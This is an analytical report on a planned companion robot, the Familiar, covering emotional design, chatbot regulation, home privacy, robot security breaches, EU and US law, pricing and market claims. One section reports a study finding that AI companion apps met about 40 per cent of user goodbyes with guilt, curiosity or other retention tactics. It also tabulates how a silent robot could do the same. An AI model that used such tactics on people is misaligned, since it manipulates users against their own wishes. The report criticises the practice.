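Knowing that a robot is a machine does not protect people from its influence. *Super cute home robots are coming, but think twice* (Lacey and Caudwell, 2017) warned about this when an earlier generation of companion robots was about to go on sale. Lacey and Caudwell noted that the makers had designed all of these robots to be extraordinarily cute, and studied how that cuteness affects people's relationship with them.

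In *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, the legal scholar Ryan Calo applies the warning to the Familiar by name. He describes the new home robots as machines "designed to charm their way into your family". *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), from the Tech Policy Lab, a research group Calo helps to lead, quotes his main point that the trouble with any technology in the home is that "someone else designed and controls it".

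Few people would call a real dog manipulative for looking miserable when its owner leaves, but engineers decide how sad the Familiar looks. They could test whether a sadder face keeps people at home, then send the more effective version to every robot in a software update. Calo's concern therefore applies even if the present team means well, because a later owner of the company could change the robot's behaviour without changing its face.

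Companion apps show how using affection to change habits can go wrong. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of popular companion apps. The apps answered about 40 per cent of them with an emotional tactic to keep the user there. In experiments with American adults, such tactics raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some said the tactics made them want to leave the app for good. One app that focused on well-being used none of these tactics, so companion apps can be designed without them.

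Those tactics used words, but most could also work without them. The examples in the right-hand column below are hypothetical, and nothing suggests that the company plans to use any of them.

| Tactic | In a chatbot | In a silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | It tells the user how lonely it will be | It droops its ears when the guardian picks up the keys |
| Curiosity | It hints at something it wants to show the user | It starts a new trick as the guardian stands up |
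| Ignoring the goodbye | It carries on the conversation | It keeps pawing after the guardian has said no |
| Restraint | It describes grabbing the user's arm | It lies down in the doorway |

Some of these movements would be innocent in another setting. Lying across someone's feet is affectionate during a film but obstructive when they are late for dinner with a friend. To avoid manipulation, the robot's designers would therefore have to look at when it uses each movement and what that makes people do, because banning particular movements would not prevent it.

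Pope, the company's creative director, told IEEE Spectrum that it must follow a "do no harm" philosophy, so that the robot does not cause unhealthy dependency or "monopolize people's attention the way a phone does". The pledge includes no definition of unhealthy dependency and no threshold for action. One simple test would be to compare how long guardians take to leave the house after putting on their shoes when the robot is switched on and when it is off. If the robot regularly delays them, the company needs to change how it says goodbye.

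### Laws written for chatbots

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI companions, but they wrote the laws for talking software. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that they are not communicating with a human. California requires similar reminders for users the operator knows are children, along with a suggestion to take a break.

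California's law covers AI systems with "a natural language interface" that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across many interactions. The Familiar meets the social-needs criterion and takes in speech, but it answers with purrs and gestures, which are hard to describe as human-like responses through a language interface. The law probably does not cover it, although a court could read the definition more broadly.

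New York's definition comes closer because it mentions emotion-recognition algorithms and systems that remember a user's preferences. But it covers only systems that also ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A robot that does not speak can do neither in the ordinary sense, so it is probably outside this law as well. If a later Familiar talks, both laws are likely to apply.

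Other rules apply whether or not a robot speaks. American consumer law forbids unfair or deceptive practices, so the company would risk breaking it by advertising health benefits without evidence. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and these could in principle include a robot's gestures.

Exemption from the chatbot laws leaves one serious gap, because neither state's law appears to require the Familiar to do anything if a guardian tells it that they want to die. Lonely people will talk to the robot, and it converts speech to text, so the software may well register the words. But the robot cannot reply with the number of a crisis line, and a nuzzle may comfort the person without getting them any help. The company could adopt a protocol in which the robot fetches someone else in the house or, if the guardian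 has agreed in advance, alerts a relative.

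## Cameras, microphones and personal data at home

An alert to a relative would send very private information out of the house, and the company says the Familiar will not do that without its guardian's agreement. This promise matters more than it would for most devices because the Familiar has to observe people closely and remember what they do to do its job.

### What the robot has to observe

The company has not published a list of what the robot records. The first two columns below are based on what the company has told reporters about the robot's behaviour, and the third gives examples of what the same information could reveal.

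| Information | Why the robot needs it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and voices | To tell its guardian from a guest | Who visits, how often and how late they stay |
| Expression, tone and posture | To decide whether to approach or back away | Depression, heavy drinking or a troubled relationship |
| Daily routines | To greet people and call them to dinner | When the house is empty |
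| Phone use | To interrupt a long session | Insomnia, and perhaps what is on the screen |
| Speech | To respond when someone talks to it | Health, money and gossip about other people |
| Children's habits | To offer alternatives to screen time | The moods of people too young to consent |

The robot cannot limit face or voice recognition to people who have agreed to it, because it has to examine a visitor's face or voice to tell that the visitor is not its guardian. This is true even if it discards the result a second later.

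Angle told TechRadar that home surveillance is not "a launch feature", so it could still be added later. He also told Koetsier that elder care is a huge opportunity, citing activity monitoring as an example. Monitoring is most useful when someone else, such as a daughter in another city, can see the results. Unlike the first Familiar, an elder-care version would therefore have a reason to send information out of the home.

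### What the company promises

The company has made five promises about data:

- **Processing on board.** Angle told Koetsier that "all compute is done onboard".
- **No streaming.** In the same interview he said, "We don't stream video or audio to the cloud."
- **Operation without the internet.** IEEE Spectrum reports that the robot will run without a connection but will not receive new features.
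- **Optional sharing.** According to Fox News, the robot stores its data itself and the owner decides when to share any with the cloud. Angle says that sharing is "optional, transparent, and for their benefit".
- **Deletion.** Of people who share data, Angle said, "They can opt out anytime, and we delete their data."

These are good promises, and few makers of camera-equipped robots have offered as much. But they come from interviews and news reports, not from a contract that a buyer could enforce. The press release from Familiar Machines & Magic is vaguer. It says the company has "established clear data governance guardrails" without describing any, and that its design "prioritizes" on-device AI, which is weaker than saying that all the AI runs on the device.

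A promise about video and audio also does not cover text. The robot transcribes speech and presumably keeps notes about the household. A year of such notes would take up about as much space as one phone photo but could reveal more than hours of video. IEEE Spectrum uses broader wording, saying the robot does not stream "private data", which should include transcripts. The company should confirm which version it means.

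Amazon says its home robot, Astro, analyses sensor data on the device to move around and follow people, but sends mapping information to the cloud. Both statements are accurate, but a buyer who read only the first could easily assume that all the data stays on the robot.

A feature added later can also change what data leaves the home. Matic's *The World's First Robot Vacuum and Mop* promises that the Matic robot vacuum processes camera data on board and immediately discards it. In August 2026 the company added the voice control that Davis tested, which relies on Gemini in the cloud. *How does Matic Cues voice & gesture control handle my data?* (Mathews, 2026) explains that the robot still detects its wake phrase and gestures on its own and sends no user information with a command. Owners can also turn the feature off. The camera promise still holds, but some speech now leaves the house.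 A Familiar that could talk might need a similar change.

### What on-device AI leaves open

Keeping data on the robot protects people mainly from the company and from anyone who breaks into its servers. If the company never receives a video, its employees cannot watch it, a court cannot order the company to hand it over, and hackers cannot steal it from the company's servers. They would have to break into each robot separately, unless the robots all shared the same flaw.

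A burglar who steals the robot also takes its record of the household, and a repair shop or second-hand buyer might get that record too. Encryption would help if the robot kept the key in a protected chip, and so would a reset that reliably erased everything. The company has not described either. It would also have to decide how a full reset should treat the backups that guardians will want in case the robot breaks.

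On-device storage does little to protect people in a household from one another. An app that lets a guardian inspect and correct the robot's memories would be useful but could also let a controlling partner check who came to the house. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) begins with a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. Fradella and colleagues note that laws against secret recording extend to devices such as robot vacuums, but that courts can still use the recordings as evidence. The safest design would keep separate memories for each adult and store as little as possible about anyone else.

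Software updates are harder to protect against because a guardian needs them to fix security flaws but cannot easily tell what else they change. An update could make the robot send out data that earlier versions kept on it, particularly if the company had changed hands.

Angle's career shows that a company that promises never to sell customers' data can still be sold itself. In 2017 Reuters reported that iRobot might reach a deal with Apple, Amazon or Google over its maps of customers' homes. After customers objected, Angle said that such information "needs to be controlled by the customer", and the company said it would never sell their data, according to MacRumors (2017). Five years later iRobot agreed to a takeover by Amazon, and after that deal failed, a Chinese manufacturer acquired the business. Familiar Machines & Magic could bind a future owner more firmly by putting its promises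 in the sales contract and designing the robot so that nobody can switch on streaming without the guardian's approval.

### How images from Roombas reached Facebook

The most relevant precedent also comes from iRobot, from when Angle ran it. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that photographs taken by Roombas in people's homes had ended up on social media. The most intimate were video stills of a young woman on a toilet. Others showed a child, and rooms in homes around the world.

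The reporter Eileen Guo told Marketplace that the robots recorded the images in testers' homes and sent them to iRobot's servers, and that iRobot then shared them with companies such as Scale AI, which organises data labelling. Labellers mark the objects in an image, such as a chair or a sock, so that software can learn to recognise them.

In a 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela did this labelling and shared at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed their work. The groups were on Facebook, Discord and elsewhere, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One worker put a black circle over the woman's face to protect her, but her face was visible in the smaller stills below.

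Angle responded in an iRobot LinkedIn post, *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development*. He wrote that the images came from development robots, which had hardware and software that customers' Roombas did not have and carried a green sticker reading "video recording in progress". The people using them were employees or paid data collectors who had agreed to the recording. He blamed the labelling company for the leak, said iRobot was ending its relationship with that company, and expressed deep regret. iRobot had also alerted the employee and the other data collector affected.

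The distinction between development robots and customers' robots matters because nothing in the investigation suggests that a Roomba bought in a shop leaked these pictures. But the distinction did not satisfy many of the testers. Nearly a dozen came forward for MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). Some had received gift cards of $30 to $120 for running the robot several times a week. The agreements that testers shared allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning, but never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at them. An iRobot spokesperson replied that tests involving labelling had their own terms.

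Clearer terms would not have resolved every tester's objections. One tester, who worked in IT at a bank, had understood that someone would tag the videos and thought iRobot had handled the disclosure responsibly. He objected to the data controls, which had allowed a contractor to copy images out of the system.

The agreements also let one person consent for everyone at home. iRobot said it encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, "including children". Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a privacy group, pointed out that testers could not control who or what a moving robot would encounter.

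Testing the device would not have revealed the problem either, because the leak happened on a contractor's screen, several steps removed from the robot. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reported that an independent security firm had examined a Roomba i3, a consumer model, and found no issues.

### What "real-world use" would require

The company says in its press release that its platform "improves through real-world use". Angle was more specific in his 2022 post, writing that better partnerships between people and robots "will always require the collection of real-world data". If he still holds that view, the Familiar will need data collected in people's homes.

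Learning from life at home need not break the promise about streaming. A robot can adapt to its own guardian without sending anything out, and the company can get training data from paid testers or from guardians who opt in. iRobot was moving towards asking owners to opt in. Owners of the Roomba j7 could choose to submit images, and Angle wrote that iRobot would use them for training in future.

The Familiar's data would be harder to make safe than iRobot's. iRobot wanted its software to recognise objects such as furniture and socks, so it could have blurred people's faces without losing much useful data. The Familiar has to recognise when someone is tired, upset or busy, so its developers most need faces and voices. If it often mistakes concentration for sadness, the obvious way to find out why is to look at recordings of people concentrating. AI models could do much of the labelling, so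 fewer people would see each image, but somebody would still have to check the difficult cases.

An opt-in form should state whether people will watch the recordings, who employs them, and in which country. Every adult in the home should have to agree, because a robot that follows people from room to room will record all of them. The form should also explain what deletion covers. Removing a video from a server is fairly simple, but a model already trained on it stays the same unless the company retrains it.

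### Recent security failures

In *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, Godwin (2026) warned in October that a robot vacuum can capture a lot of information about a home. Calo similarly warns that the Familiar, like any machine that can connect to the internet, brings security concerns. Several recent cases show what can happen when security fails.

In February 2026 The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal had gained access to about 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums around the world while trying to steer his own with a game controller. He could see through their cameras and view floor plans of the homes. DJI said it had fixed the flaw. A robot that never sends video to its maker's servers would avoid much of this risk, so the case supports Angle's design.

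An AI toy had a similar failure a month earlier. The security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found that Bondu, which makes a talking stuffed animal, had left more than 50,000 records of children's conversations, including names and birth dates, open to anyone with a Google account. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used it. The Familiar does not hold conversations, but children will talk to it anyway, and its transcripts could be just as revealing if they left the robot.

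A robot can still be hacked when it is disconnected from the internet. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the four-legged Go2. It allowed someone within Bluetooth range to take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Someone who took over a Familiar might be able to watch a family and move the robot, for instance into the path of a person walking to the bathroom at night. Guardians would be safer if the robot had a physical switch that cut power to its cameras and microphones, although it could not walk around safely with them off.

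### Rules for a robot sold in 2027

The European Union has the strictest rules that would apply to the Familiar, although the company has not announced plans to sell it there. Several of these rules take effect close to the planned launch.

| Rule | Applies from | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment | 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected devices must protect networks and personal data |
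| Amended US children's privacy rule | 22 April 2026 for most new duties | Companies need tighter limits on keeping and sharing children's data |
| EU AI Act, transparency | 2 August 2026 | Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Makers must manage risks, keep records and meet standards for accuracy and security |
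| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Products must be secure by default and receive security updates |

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that infers from a smile that a person is happy meets this definition, while software that only detects the smile does not. The company advertises a robot that responds to stress and bad moods, so it would struggle to argue that the definition does not apply.

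The act lists such systems as high-risk. Amendments now in force delayed the duties for listed systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the delay did not cover most transparency duties.

A Familiar that reached the European market before 2 December 2027 could avoid the high-risk duties at first, because the act exempts existing systems until their makers change the design significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarified this grace period. However, the robot is supposed to keep improving, and a major update to how it reads emotions could end the exemption.

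The transparency duty also has a large gap, because it falls on whoever uses the system and the act excludes people using AI in their private lives. A guardian would therefore not have to tell dinner guests that the robot was reading their faces. A care home would have to tell residents and visitors, and would face a further problem with its staff because the act has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025.

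European data-protection law generally exempts what people do within their own households, but it would apply to the company as soon as a robot sent it personal data.

**Product security.** The Cyber Resilience Act will normally require makers to provide security updates for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. That would fit the company's promise of a relationship lasting years. Unlike the AI Act with its grace period, the Cyber Resilience Act will apply its main duties to every robot placed on the market after 11 December 2027, even if the model went on sale earlier. Makers must already report flaws that attackers are exploiting, including those in older products.

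**Children in the United States.** The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that are directed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting a child's data. The company sells the Familiar to adults and says it is not a toy, but Angle also promotes it as a way to get children away from screens. If data never leaves the robot, the company probably isn't collecting it under the law, but sharing the data would change that. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, added face and voice templates to the definition of personal information. It also said that companies need separate parental consent to pass a child's data to a third party to train AI. A labelling firm that works only on the company's behalf might not count as a third party, so the new consent rule might not have covered an arrangement like iRobot's.

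In September 2025 the US government accused the robot toy maker Apitor of breaking COPPA by letting another company's software in its app collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Embodied, the maker of Moxie, took more care and submitted to outside oversight by a certification service, according to its *Privacy policy*. Familiar Machines & Magic could do the same even if it believes COPPA does not apply.

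Adults in the United States have less specific protection, but the ban on unfair and deceptive practices would apply if the company broke its promises. Willison (2026) quotes what appears to be an FTC statement about a service that claimed to listen to people at home. According to the statement, clicking through mandatory terms is not "opt-in consent" for using voice data from inside a home, so a consent box buried in the Familiar's set-up screen might not be enough.

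Salon mentions that Amazon's Alexa kept children's voice messages after they were supposedly deleted. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle the government's case.

### What an outside tester would need

A tester should start with several robots bought anonymously, since units supplied by the company might run different software. The simplest check is to record everything a robot sends over the home network for a few weeks, including during set-up and after an update. Video would be easy to spot, because even a low-quality stream of one megabit per second would add up to almost 11 gigabytes a day. But a transcript of 16,000 words, roughly what one person says in a day, takes up only about 100 kilobytes and could be hidden in an ordinary status report. To find it, the tester would need the company's help to read the encrypted traffic.

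The tester could check the offline promise by disconnecting one robot for three months and seeing whether it adapted as well as a connected one.

The tester would also need to remove a robot's storage and try to read it before and after a factory reset. To check whether the robot stores data about people who never consented, the tester could invite a volunteer to visit and then search the robot's memory for any trace of that person.

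Checking that the company has deleted a household's data requires access to its internal systems. A tester could invent a household whose data includes a distinctive phrase, such as the name of a nonexistent aunt, share that data with the company and then opt out. After a stated period, a search of the company's servers, its backups and its contractors' systems should not find the phrase. The company would also have to disclose which models it had trained on the data and whether it had retrained them.

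Finally, the tester would need a list of every contractor that handles recordings, and logs showing who opened each file and whether they could copy it. The tester's report should name the software version tested, because the next update could make the findings out of date.

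## What it may cost and who would buy it

Familiar keeps its data at home, so it has to carry its own computer, which adds to the owner's cost. Angle has not published a price, but he has compared the cost to a pet's in two different senses. Business Insider reports that the upfront price will be similar to that of a pet, while Crowe reports that the cost will be similar to that of owning a dog. A shelter might charge $100 for a dog and a breeder $3,000, and either dog then needs food and vet care for ten years or more.

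Salon called the comparison "so broad as to feel deliberately meaningless". That is slightly harsh, since the comparison seems to rule out a price like the $20,000 that the robot maker 1X charges for a humanoid, according to The Next Web. But it still allows a wide range of lower prices.

### What a pet's budget would cover

IEEE Spectrum cites a source that puts the low end for a cat at around $65 a month, and a dog at closer to $100. Over longer periods, those figures come to:

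| | Per month | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | $65 | $2,340 | $7,800 |
| Dog | $100 | $3,600 | $12,000 |

The largest total is about five times the smallest. Many real pets cost more than this, especially if they fall seriously ill.

Angle apparently plans to charge an upfront price and a subscription fee. Semafor's *iRobot founder faces Chinese market again* reports that he wants to lower the initial cost and add a subscription, which would bring in more money over time. Particle.news' *Roomba Creator Unveils Startup and Furry AI Companion Prototype*, an aggregator's summary, also describes an upfront purchase and a monthly fee. The company has not announced terms for either.

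The next table shows the largest monthly fee that would keep a Familiar within each pet budget. Each fee is the total budget minus the purchase price, divided by the number of months. The $1,000 and $2,500 prices are the ends of a range that Koetsier suggested to Angle, who neither confirmed nor rejected it.

| Purchase price | Cat budget, 3 years | Dog budget, 3 years | Cat budget, 10 years | Dog budget, 10 years |
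|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $51 | $86 | $61 | $96 |
| $1,000 | $37 | $72 | $57 | $92 |
| $2,500 | Over budget | $31 | $44 | $79 |

The ten-year columns are based on one robot lasting the whole time without repairs. If a guardian had to replace a $2,500 robot after five years, the fee that fits the dog budget would fall from $79 to $58.

It is unclear what the fee would pay for. A chatbot company can justify a fee by the cost of running its servers, but the Familiar's AI runs on the robot and is supposed to work offline. The company could charge for new behaviours that connected robots download, or for a repair plan similar to pet insurance. Charging for the robot's ordinary behaviour would be much harder to defend, because a guardian who stopped paying would in effect lose the companion.

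A subscription would also complicate Renfrew's statement that the company does not profit from people's time with the robot. The fee would not rise with use, but the company would lose it when the guardian cancelled, even if the guardian cancelled because the robot had done its job.

### Why a walking robot is expensive

The low cost of the motor unit Angle showed TechRadar matters because the robot needs many of these units. If each of its 23 degrees of freedom has its own, every extra $10 per unit adds $230 to the cost of the robot.

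A rough estimate shows how quickly the parts add up. Suppose a motor unit costs $20, which is a guess, and the computer costs $249, the price at which Nvidia has sold its smallest Jetson Orin developer kit:

23 × $20 + $249 = $709

That leaves out the battery, cameras, touch sensors, coat, assembly and shipping. Hardware companies often charge at least twice what their parts cost, which would put the Familiar above $1,400. The company could charge $500 only if it expected subscriptions to cover the loss.

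Other makers have cut costs by leaving out the legs or making the robot very small. Realbotix wanted to undercut humanoids that walk, so its companion robots are little more than a torso, according to Thompson (2026) in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*. The tiny Microduck costs $399 and is meant for AI developers, according to Fried (2026) in *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*. Unitree's four-legged Go2 may be the closest comparison. Its basic version has sold for about $1,600, which suggests that a walking robot of roughly the right size can fit a dog's three-year budget, although the Go2 has a hard shell and no expressive face.

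Memory chips, which became scarce in 2026 as AI data centres bought more of them, could raise the cost further. Angle has not discussed memory prices, so this is an inference. The Familiar's computer uses the same general type of memory as a phone, and a start-up placing small orders has little bargaining power. If the memory cost $60 more than planned and the company charged twice its parts cost, the price would rise by $120, or $3.33 a month over three years, which most buyers could afford. The company might instead fit less memory to avoid raising the price, but this would limit the AI models the robot could run.

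Low upfront prices also tie up cash. Parts for the first 10,000 robots would cost about $7.1 million at $709 each, nearly a quarter of the $30 million the company has raised. If it sold them for $500 each, it would have to recover at least $2.1 million of that from subscriptions, and guardians who lost interest early would cancel before their payments covered the shortfall on their robots.

### Robot pets people can already buy

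The Familiar will enter a busier market than Jibo or Kuri did. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Forget getting a puppy for Christmas* recommended nine AI pets as gifts, including Casio's Moflin and several desktop robots. Angle told Semafor that existing companies have helped legitimise the field, in which Asian manufacturers have a head start.

The prices below are launch or list prices, and shops may charge something different.

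| Robot | Price | Movement | Voice | Internet | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwitchBot Kata Friends | $700 | Three wheels | Coos and chirps | Needed for app features, not for basic behaviour | Yes, after a 15-day trial |
| Tombot Jennie | None in the June 2026 announcement | Moves like a puppy but stays in place | Puppy sounds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Casio Moflin | $429 in the US | Wriggles in place | Chirps | App is optional | None required |
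| Groove X Lovot | More than ¥500,000 in Japan | Wheels | Wordless sounds | Needed for some functions | Monthly fee |
| Sony Aibo | $2,899 in the US | Four legs | Barks | Needed for its personality to develop | Cloud plan, with the first three years included in the US |
| Familiar | Not announced | Four legs | Animal-like sounds | Needed for new features | Apparently planned |

Salon gives a range of $1,500 to $3,000 for Aibo, so some buyers may pay much less than the US list price.

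None of these robots holds a conversation, so the Familiar will stand out for its legs rather than its silence. Aibo is the only other one that walks, and it is about the size of a large chihuahua. The Familiar could match Aibo's price, which is four times that of a Kata Friends, but the company would have to convince buyers that walking and a larger body are worth the difference.

Kata Friends is probably the most instructive rival. Like the Familiar, it is a plush, bear-like robot that runs AI on board, recognises faces and returns to its charger by itself. Davis (2026) lived with one for two weeks for *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*. His daughter carried it around the house, and after a few days it would chirp and rush towards either of them, waving its arms. He thought it would have been a fine product at $700 if it had simply kept doing this.

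Davis concluded that features locked behind a subscription had "utterly ruined" the robot he reviewed and that it was useless without one. The robot made his daughter cry, and he ended up talking to her about mortality. His review shows that on-device AI does not guarantee that a robot will keep working for someone who stops paying, because the company can still switch off its features. People considering a Familiar therefore have reason to ask which behaviours would survive a cancelled subscription, and the company could put the answer in the sales contract.

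Jennie has a narrower market. The Next Web's *Tombot raises $7m to bring its robotic dog Jennie to market* (2026) describes a robotic Labrador puppy, mainly for people with dementia and others who cannot keep a real dog. Tombot raised the money for manufacturing from healthcare and ageing-services investors and planned to start shipping in autumn 2026. Unlike Angle's abstract bear, Jennie is designed to look as much as possible like a real dog of eight to ten weeks. If both robots reach buyers, sales and returns will test Angle's design better than any survey of photographs.

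### A million Familiars and every Roomba

Angle told Crowe that a million Familiars would be worth more than all the Roombas sold so far, "by a large margin". Comparing revenue is the simplest way to test this.

iRobot's annual reports show revenue of about $15 million in 2002, when the first Roomba went on sale, a peak of nearly $1.6 billion in 2021, and about $680 million in 2024. All 23 years add up to roughly $14 billion. Divided by the 50 million robots that Angle's team says it sold, that is $280 each, which is believable for a product that started at $199 and that iRobot sold largely through retailers.

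$14 billion ÷ 1 million Familiars = $14,000 per Familiar

A guardian who spent as much on a Familiar as on a dog would pay $12,000 over ten years and reach $14,000 after 11 years and 8 months. On a cat's budget, reaching $14,000 would take almost 18 years. A million guardians on the dog budget would pay $3.6 billion in three years, about a quarter of iRobot's total.

The $14 billion is partly too high because it includes robot mops and, until 2016, military robots. Roombas alone may have brought in about $12 billion, which a million guardians on the dog budget would just match after ten years. The $14 billion is also partly too low, because it leaves out the retailers' share of the price and a dollar in 2005 bought more than one does now. None of these adjustments would make the Familiar worth more than the Roomba "by a large margin" if it cost about as much as a pet.

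Angle may have meant profit or company value rather than revenue. iRobot's total profit would be much easier to match, since the company lost more than $700 million between 2022 and 2024, roughly as much as it had earned in its earlier profitable years. As for value, a million people paying $50 a month would bring in $600 million a year, and investors might well value such a business above the $1.7 billion that Amazon first offered for iRobot. However, Angle spoke of Roombas sold, not of what iRobot was worth.

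Selling a million would itself be remarkable. Sony reportedly sold a little over 150,000 of the original Aibo in seven years.

### Where the $2.5 trillion comes from

Angle puts the market for all physical AI at $5 trillion and assigns half of it to machines that connect with people. He has not said who produced either number. He told Business Insider only that "it's estimated". TechFirst's *Just maybe, the robot you actually want isn't a humanoid*, Koetsier's written account of their interview, says the total "gets quoted". In its press release, the company calls consumer robots the other half of the opportunity but gives no dollar figure.

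Angle may have started from a 2025 forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that the market for humanoid robots could reach $5 trillion by 2050. That forecast does not support his split, because Morgan Stanley expected about nine in ten of those humanoids to do industrial or commercial work. He may have used another source or made the split himself.

He has also described the figure as two different quantities. He told Koetsier it was a total addressable market, which means what sellers could take in if they reached every potential customer. He told Business Insider it was market value that companies will create, which could include the price of their shares. Neither is a forecast of robot pet sales. Familiar Machines & Magic says in its press release that its half covers any place where people and machines meet, "not just within the home", so it would presumably include robots in shops and hospitals.

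Angle's figure of $2.5 trillion over 20 years averages $125 billion a year. At $100 a month, reaching it would take about 104 million households paying continuously for all 20 years. The Next Web cites a forecast from the research firm Fact.MR that the market for elderly-care companion robots will grow from $480 million in 2025 to just over $1.2 billion in 2035. Angle's yearly average is about 100 times that 2035 figure, though the forecast covers a narrower market, one of those the Familiar would enter first.

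The figure may help to attract investors, but it says very little about how many Familiars people will buy.

### Who is supposed to buy one

According to Business Insider, the company will aim first at older adults who would enjoy a pet but not the work of caring for one, and at people who want to look after their well-being. IEEE Spectrum describes the buyer more broadly as an adult buying for themselves or their family. Angle also imagines the robot playing with a five-year-old who would otherwise be on an iPad. Matarić, the company's adviser, told the Associated Press that it could be especially useful in nursing homes, and Angle has mentioned elder care and help for parents as later specialties.

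These groups would judge the same price differently. A retired person who has decided against another dog might see $100 a month as money they would have spent on the dog. For the pet owners Angle counts among his keenest early adopters, the Familiar would be an additional pet, so a household with one dog would double its spending on pets. Parents are more likely to compare the Familiar with a tablet they already own, or with a $700 Kata Friends. Lonely older people on a small pension might be unable to afford either a dog or a Familiar, and New York State already gives some of them simpler robot pets for free.

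The company's descriptions of the robot are also inconsistent. Its website presents Familiars as ideal for people who want a pet but can't own one, according to CNET's *Roomba Inventor Now Wants You to Own an AI Robot Pet*, while Renfrew insists that the robot does not replace pets. Salon asks why anyone who can adopt a shelter animal would choose the robot, and why anyone who can't would prefer it to a simpler product such as MetaCat. The company's best answer is probably the coaching, since neither a cat nor a simple robot cat will try to get someone off their phone, but coaching is also the part of the product with the least evidence behind it.

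Price will also affect owners' patience with the robot, since IEEE Spectrum notes that customers' willingness to forgive mistakes depends heavily on what they paid. Owners might find it endearing when a $500 robot misreads a mood once an evening, but the same mistake might infuriate them if they had paid $2,500.

### What evidence of demand there is

Familiar Machines & Magic has published no figures on pre-orders or deposits and no survey results. It invites people to sign up on its website but has not said how many have. Renfrew told BBC Science Focus that certain groups had shown "particularly strong interest", without naming them or explaining how the company had measured it. Angle's remark about pet owners is similarly weak evidence of demand, since people can easily express enthusiasm for a robot before they know its price.

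He also told TechRadar that people pet their animals for more than an hour a day. This is evidence that people want something to stroke, but real animals already satisfy that want, and people might not pay for a robot to do it.

Tombot had over 23,000 pre-orders and waitlist sign-ups for its robot Jennie before it shipped any. That number is hard to interpret because it combines people who ordered with people who only left their details. If a tenth of them eventually bought the robot, Tombot would have about 2,300 customers.

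The Familiar's maker could learn much more about demand by announcing a price, taking refundable deposits, and reporting how many people completed the purchase after seeing the subscription terms. The share of buyers still paying a year later would be even more informative, since they would provide most of the revenue. "Do we know exactly how it's going to land? I don't," Angle told IEEE Spectrum, though he added that he was certain it would work.
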